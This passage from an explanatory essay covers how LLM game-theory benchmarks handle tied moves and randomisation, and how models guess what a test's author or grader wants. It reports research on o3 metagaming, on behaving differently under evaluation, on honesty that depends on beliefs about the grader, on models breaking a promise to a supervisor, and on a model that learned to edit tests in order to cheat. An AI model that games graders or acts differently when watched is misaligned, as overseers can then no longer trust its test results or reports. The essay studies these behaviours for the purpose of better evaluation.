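The distortion can reverse a ranking. If Model 1 had solved only 50 of the 70 games, it would have scored 77 and still beaten Model 2. Model 2 would have to solve 68 of the 70 to reach 83.

Adding more games of the same kind wouldn't help. With 1,000 games and the same share of ties, the expected gap would still be 12 points, but it would look much more statistically reliable.

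The 27 matches alone don't show that Model 1 was guessing what the author wanted. If the author usually listed the preferred move first, a model that always took the first option would match the author's choice just as often.

### Finding ties before release

The most direct remedy is to solve every game before releasing the benchmark. This takes little compute for a small payoff table, where a program can find each player's best responses, list the equilibria and flag any position with more than one best move.

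*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related check on its benchmark of 1,535 stories about AI risks, each built on one of six two-player games. A program confirmed that 1,530 of the stories had payoffs in the right order for the intended game. But the models normally read only the story, not the payoffs, and two moves with equal payoffs may not seem equally good in the story.

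Printing the payoffs would make ties explicit, but it also changes how models play. When Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to the stories, models chose equilibrium moves 7.7 percentage points more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 10.6 points less often. With the story removed, models chose the equilibrium move in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

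Whether two outcomes tie can also depend on the scoring criterion. In Chicken, two drivers drive towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 3 points if both swerve, while a lone swerver gets 1 and the other driver 5. Both outcomes total 6 points, so they tie if the benchmark rewards the highest total. If it rewards the highest payoff for the worse-off player, mutual swerving is better because each driver gets 3 points, while a lone swerver gets only 1. Cobben and colleagues found that ties in total payoff were common in their Chicken scenarios, and their scoring formula accepts any outcome with the highest total.

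Chess is too large to solve completely, so evaluators rely on a chess engine. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), Epoch AI simulated games and used the Stockfish engine at full strength to find positions with a single best move that the simulated player had missed. It also removed positions in which the best move was an obvious capture. Because each remaining position has only one right answer, the benchmark can fairly require an exact match with the answer key. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) applies the same filter to 100 positions from a game that it keeps secret so that developers can't prepare for it.

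The filter has drawbacks. Epoch AI got only about one usable chess position from every five simulated games. More importantly, the benchmark no longer covers positions with several good moves, which are common in real play, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles them. The filter also depends on the engine's judgement, and Epoch AI could not establish afterwards which version of Stockfish it had used. Outsiders can't check the secret game for remaining ties because its positions are unpublished.

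*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes an ambiguity check for questions that have no solver. An LLM is given the intended answer and a pool of other candidates, and reports whether any of the others is also fully correct. The same check would work for a game described only in words, although an LLM may miss a tie that a solver would catch.

### Scoring the ties that remain

When several moves are tied for best, a benchmark can accept all of them. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) did this for chess puzzles. If a player could force checkmate in three moves, it accepted any move that left a forced mate in two, even if that move differed from the published solution. *ChessArena* (2025) requires every move in a puzzle to match the published solution, but it also has a separate measure that compares a move's winning chances with those of all the legal moves.

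In the invented benchmark, accepting both tied moves would give each model 86 points. This removes the false gap, but if the tied moves are the only ones available, a model gets 30 of those points whichever move it picks. If there are also worse moves, the tied positions still test whether a model avoids them.

An LLM judge is a poor substitute for a list of optimal moves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order in which answers are presented biases LLM judges, most strongly when the answers are close in quality. Tied moves are equally good, so this bias could decide the score.

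Reporting ties separately is probably the better default. Both models would then score 80% on the games with one best move, and the report would separately list how often they matched the author's preferred move in ties, which was 90% for Model 1 and 50% for Model 2. These tie rates don't measure skill, but the 90% suggests that Model 1 isn't choosing among tied moves at random. Excluding ties from the main score also shrinks the sample from 100 games to 70, which raises the standard error at 80% accuracy from 4.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

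The order and labels of the moves can also distort scores, and shuffling them deals with this. In GT-HarmBench's 180 coordination scenarios, with the payoffs shown, pairs of models chose the same option 85% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell by an average of 10.5 points. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell by only 3–6 points, so these models probably relied more on the content of the options.

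A thorough shuffle needs many versions of each game. Foster used 12, combining three pairs of letters with both ways of assigning them to the moves and both orders. An evaluator who saw only the average over these versions might think a model was randomising when it wasn't. Gemma 4 always took the first move in the tied game, but since each move came first equally often, it chose each one 50% of the time on average. Shuffling also won't stop a model from guessing the author's preference if the guess depends on what the moves mean.

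### Scoring games that call for randomising

When the best strategy is to randomise, marking single moves makes little sense, so the evaluator should run the game many times and compare how often the model chooses each move with the equilibrium frequencies. In the version of matching pennies with the largest prize for Row, Row's equilibrium strategy is to play Top 50% of the time, but the models chose Top at least 95% of the time when they reasoned in writing. Any one of those moves is defensible, but an opponent could easily exploit the overall pattern.

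A model might fail to randomise because it doesn't see that it should, or because it can't. Foster separated these causes with a task that had no opponent and told the model how often to choose each option. When told to choose a letter with probability one third, the models chose it 0–4% of the time. With access to a random-number tool, they chose it 31–40% of the time, so the tool largely fixed their inability to randomise.

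The tool didn't always solve the first problem. In matching pennies, Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the payoffs were symmetric, but in only 7% when Row's top prize was larger. In that version, it still chose Top almost every time as Row. Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium play.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) made randomising even easier by giving the model a random move each round, which it could use or ignore. In the game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each horse once, without first seeing the opponent's choice. The faster horse wins the round, and choosing uniformly at random is an equilibrium.

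Yang compared the hypothesis that the model was deliberately randomising with the hypothesis that it was ignoring the suggestion. In this method, with seven horses left, following the suggestion counts as 4.6 times more likely if the model was randomising, and choosing another horse counts as 2.5 times more likely if it was ignoring the suggestion. The two weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions whatever the prompt. The three stronger ones followed them more often when told that random play was the equilibrium. This may show only that they responded to a hint, since the prompt gave them the conclusion they would otherwise have had to work out.

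The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker, more predictable opponents. This can be good play, because the best response to a predictable opponent is usually one particular move. A benchmark that penalised every departure from the equilibrium frequencies would count it as a mistake, so the evaluator should specify the opponent or use one that plays the equilibrium strategy.

A benchmark can instead score how much an opponent could gain from the model's habits. If Row always plays Top in the game with the $40 prize, Column can earn $20 a round by playing Right, compared with $15 in equilibrium. Foster estimated such gains by using half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best move, then testing that move on the other half. Even with the random-number tool, an opponent could earn 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

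Either method requires many runs. If a model should play a move half the time, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points after 120 runs and still about 4.5 after 480.

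## Testing whether the model chose what it thought the author wanted

Models sometimes write about a test's author when they play games. Kimi K2.6, for example, wrote that puzzles about copies are often designed to elicit cooperation. An evaluator still has to find out whether such a belief affected the move and, if so, whether that makes the measurement misleading.

### Interpretation, tie-breaking and override

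A model can use a guess about the author to interpret an ambiguous rule, to break a tie, or to override a better move.

Suppose the prompt for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ends with "try to get the highest score". The author could mean as many points as possible or more points than the opponent. In a long match, cooperating often earns many points, but a player can finish ahead only by defecting at least once while the other cooperates. The model has to decide which goal the author probably meant before it can calculate how to play.

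In tie-breaking, the model calculates that two moves earn the same and picks the one it thinks the author prefers. In an override, it calculates that defecting earns more but cooperates anyway, because it thinks the author is looking for kindness.

Override is the main threat to measuring strategic skill. A model that finds the best move but plays another because it thinks the author wants it gets the same score as a model that never found the best move. Guessing what the author wants can also inflate a score, because a model that can't analyse the game can still choose the best move if the wording reveals that the author prefers it.

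Interpretation is mostly harmless, since every player has to understand the rules. It becomes a problem if two models read the same sentence differently, because they are then playing different games and their scores aren't comparable. The evaluator can usually fix this by rewriting the sentence. Tie-breaking distorts a skill score only if the answer key accepts just one of the tied moves. It can still mislead someone measuring how cooperative a model is, because the choice may reflect the wording of the test.

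A model that gives up points to do what it thinks the author wants isn't necessarily making a mistake. If nobody told it to maximise its points, it might reasonably give some weight to what the author seems to want. An evaluator measuring skill should therefore state the goal in the prompt, for example "your only aim is to earn as many points as you can". If the model stops giving up points once this sentence is added, it was probably interpreting an unclear goal.

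### Reasoning about graders during training

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's outputs, so training favors models that can infer what the grader rewards, an ability that helps them do well on many different tasks.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how this kind of reasoning developed in the company's o3 model. They call it metagaming and define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose an action inside it.

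Researchers used an automated monitor to label reasoning traces from part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common both in tests of engineering ability and in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Remarks about being in an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tests.

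One of the five settings that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined closely was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The setting pushed the model to pursue a goal and tested whether it would deceive to raise its score. They discuss the five settings together and give no separate rate of metagaming for the game in their text, so it is unclear how common it was there.

In one setting, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the traces stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The increase also depended on incentives. In a quiz, the researchers told the model either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. Over training, reasoning about being evaluated increased only when a high score would block deployment.

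A model can write more about graders without acting differently. In one task, the model filled in a survey about itself and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board. During training, it reasoned more about oversight and considered more theories about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that the reason for such actions is "not directly interpretable" from the reasoning trace. A long trace may contain several incompatible guesses about the scoring, and a reader can't tell which, if any, determined the action.

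As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "watchers" for things outside the scenario, and researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. An evaluator who searched game rationales for "author" or "grader" would miss these references.

Safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In an impossible coding task, the metagaming rate was 62.1% at the end of the reinforcement learning the researchers studied and 58.3% in the released o3. In another setting, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but the researchers don't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

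### Teaching a model opposed beliefs about graders and users

Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about a grader affect its behaviour by changing those beliefs and observing what the model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with several models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Reward-seeking differs from metagaming because a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, or follow a grader's preferences without mentioning them.

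They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

gap = P(comprehension | grader prefers it, users prefer loops) − P(comprehension | grader prefers loops, users prefer it)

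A positive gap means that the model's choices favour what the grader prefers. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The two parties need opposite preferences because a model may generalise from one party to another. In an earlier version of the test with only one party, the researchers taught a model that European law favours comprehensions. They had already trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it used comprehensions. Its behaviour changed, but its aim was not to please European regulators.

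Højmark and colleagues chose matters of style with no correct answer, which are similar to ties in a game. On short Python tasks, the gap between grader and users was 29 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 83 points for a version of the same model that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests.

The researchers also compared four stages of o3's training on 14 sets of coding tasks, using three style choices. On average, the model sided with the grader more strongly in later stages, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, how strongly it favored one side changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some of the others.

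Another experiment was closer to an override. To get permission to work on a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using the tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of o3's training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
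|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents, so most of the difference comes from the model becoming honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This is strong evidence that its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. But the researchers attached no payoff to honesty, so the experiment doesn't show how many points a model would give up in a game to please a grader.

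The method seems reasonably sound. When the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so released models may behave differently.

### Putting the preference in the prompt

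Few evaluators can retrain a model on thousands of documents. An easier method, which Højmark and colleagues also tried, is to state the preferences in the prompt. They gave the model a short Python task, told it that one party rewards a certain style and another rewards the opposite, and then swapped the two parties' preferences.

The early and late versions of o3 both sided with the grader in every arrangement. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users was 56 points for the early version and 69 for the late one, and the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership was 50 and 48. When the preferences were elsewhere in the prompt, the early version had the larger gaps. The prompt method showed that both versions followed the grader, but it didn't reproduce the increase between versions that the researchers had found by changing the models' beliefs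 through training.

The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the late model reasoned more about the test itself. A stated conflict between two parties looks like a test, and a model that notices this may try to work out what the tester wants. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" When the researchers added a short label that made the task look like a test, GPT-5.5 went from favouring the grader by 19 and 40 points to disfavouring it by 9 and 5. The late version of o3 was also worse at following instructions in general, which could have reduced its gaps.

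The models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about each party's wishes. That instruction makes the effect easier to detect, but probably also larger than it would be in an ordinary test. An evaluator can put cues about the author in a prompt to learn whether a particular model responds to them. Comparing how strongly different models respond is riskier, because one model may be more likely than another to recognise the cue as a test.

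### From coding style to tied games

No study seems to have measured whether models break ties in games by guessing what the author wants. Researchers sometimes exclude games with ties. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares models with people but leaves out 376 of 1,208 games because of tied payoffs. Aharon and colleagues studied which tied options stand out to players, not what models think the author prefers.

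The link to games is therefore an inference. Models reason about graders in a range of tests, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, and some choose between equally good ways of writing code according to what they think the grader prefers. They could plausibly choose between equally good moves in the same way. But the coding models had learned the grader's preferences from thousands of documents or read them in the prompt, whereas most game prompts contain only faint hints about the author, so the effect in ordinary game evaluations could be much smaller.

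### An experiment with cues about the author

An evaluator can test whether the model chose what it thought the author wanted by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing a cue about which move the author favours. Suppose the evaluator tells the model that the other player has already cooperated and will earn 10 points whatever the model does. The model earns 10 points for cooperating, and for defecting it earns 10 in the tied version and 9 in the other. Half of the prompts begin with "the author wrote this question to show the strengths of cooperating", and the other half use "defecting" instead of "cooperating".

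With 200 runs of each version, the invented results are:

| Game | Cooperation when the author favours cooperating | Cooperation when the author favours defecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both moves earn 10 points | 82% | 34% | 48 points |
| Cooperating earns 1 point more | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

The cue has a large effect when the moves are tied and hardly any when cooperating is better. This indicates that the model uses the cue to break ties but rarely follows it over a better move. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for the first effect and 4.5 for the second, so the second effect, which is 3 points, could be due to chance.

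The evaluator should also run a game in which defecting earns 1 point more, because models often lean towards cooperation and this model might have cooperated in the second game for that reason. If it cooperated much more often when the author favoured cooperating, even though cooperating earned it 1 point less, that would be an override.

Percentages can make the cue look weaker than it is, because a rate that is already near 100% can't rise much further. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* describes choices with a model that avoids this problem:

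ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + λg

Here P is the probability of a move and g is the number of points by which it beats the alternative. α measures the tendency to choose the move when both moves earn the same number of points, and λ measures how strongly each additional point affects the choice.

When the author favours defecting, the invented results give α = −0.66 and λ = 3.25 for cooperation. Suppose changing the cue raises α to 1.52, which matches the 82% in the tied game, and leaves λ unchanged. Cooperation in the second game would then be 93% under the original cue and 99% under the new one. The difference between cues would be 48 points in the tied game and 6 in the second, even though changing the cue raises α by the same amount in both.

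The small difference in the second game could therefore mean either that the model considers the author only when there is a tie, or that the cue always pushes it towards the author's favourite but a full point usually outweighs the push. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by making cooperating only a tenth of a point better than defecting. When the author favours defecting, the model should then cooperate just 42% of the time if the push is constant, but more than 90% of the time if it uses the cue only to break ties.

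### What the rationales would miss

Suppose that only 15% of the rationales in the tied game mention the author. The cue changed the cooperation rate by 48 percentage points, so it must have determined the move in at least 48% of runs. Even if every rationale that mentions the author comes from one of those runs, an evaluator who read only the rationales would miss the other 33 points, more than two thirds of the cue's effect.

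Mentioning the author's apparent preference in its written reasons doesn't prove that the preference influenced the model's move. A model could write that the author seems to favour cooperating but that this is irrelevant, and then cooperate for another reason.

Some evidence suggests a similar mismatch in real models. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 explicitly reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The size of the difference is uncertain because an LLM assigned these labels, and the researchers caution that the labels were noisy.

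### Other ways a cue can affect the move

A cue can affect a move in several ways, so a change in behaviour doesn't show that the model was guessing what the author wanted.

**The cue may act as an instruction.** A model could read "the author favours cooperating" as a polite request to cooperate. It would then be obeying the prompt rather than inferring an unstated wish. A less direct cue, such as the title of the collection the question comes from, reduces this risk. The evaluator can also add a version with an explicit request to cooperate. If the request changes play in the game with a better move and the cue does not, the model probably treats them differently.

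**The model may treat the cue as information about the opponent.** If a test seems to be about trust, a model may expect the other player to cooperate, especially if that player is another LLM with the same prompt. That expectation would change its best response in many games. The invented game avoids this problem by fixing the other player's move and payoff.

Naming the move the author favours may make it stand out, and the model could choose it for that reason alone. To control for this, the evaluator can mention both moves, for example by writing that the author favours cooperating and that a group of earlier players favoured defecting, and then swap the moves in a second version. If the model follows the author in both versions, the mere mention of a move can't explain its choices.

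**Any added sentence may change the move.** The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that extra information in a prompt can influence models' play in economic games relatively easily. The evaluator therefore needs a control that replaces the cue with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about when the author wrote the question. If cooperation in the tied game were 60% with this sentence, one cue would have raised it by 22 points and the other would have lowered it by 26.

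### Whether such reasoning is ordinary

One objection to the concept of metagaming is that any capable model infers where its prompt came from. An LLM receives only text, and to understand text it has to consider who might have written it and why. Players of a tabletop game know what belongs to the game because they have read the rulebook. A model has no separate rulebook, so it can find out whether the author regards the grading as part of the task only by thinking about the author, which already counts as going outside the scenario. Some authors would also want the model to consider how they will judge its answer, because that is part of understanding what a good answer is.

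A comment on the blog post *rl creates split personas* points out that clever students, too, often think about what an examiner rewards, and that some awareness of graders is sometimes justified.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept much of this. They describe metagaming as a broad category of useful reasoning and write that it "does not in itself cause harm". Their definition also excludes cases where the scenario contains all the available information about feedback and oversight. They are concerned that a model may behave well because of its beliefs about what is rewarded, and that its behaviour could then change when those beliefs do.

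The objection is right that a remark about the author is not evidence of a fault, and that the boundary of a scenario is often unclear. It is less persuasive as a defence of a test score. A student who guesses an answer from the examiner's phrasing is behaving normally, but the mark still overstates what the student knows about the subject. The experiment with cues measures only whether the cue changes the move, so it doesn't depend on where the scenario ends.

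Evaluators can remove some of the ambiguity by stating in the prompt that if two moves earn the same number of points, both will count as correct. If the 48-point difference then disappeared, the model had probably been trying to match the answer key. If the difference remained, the model would be following the cue for some other reason, such as a wish to please the author or the prominence of the move that the cue named.
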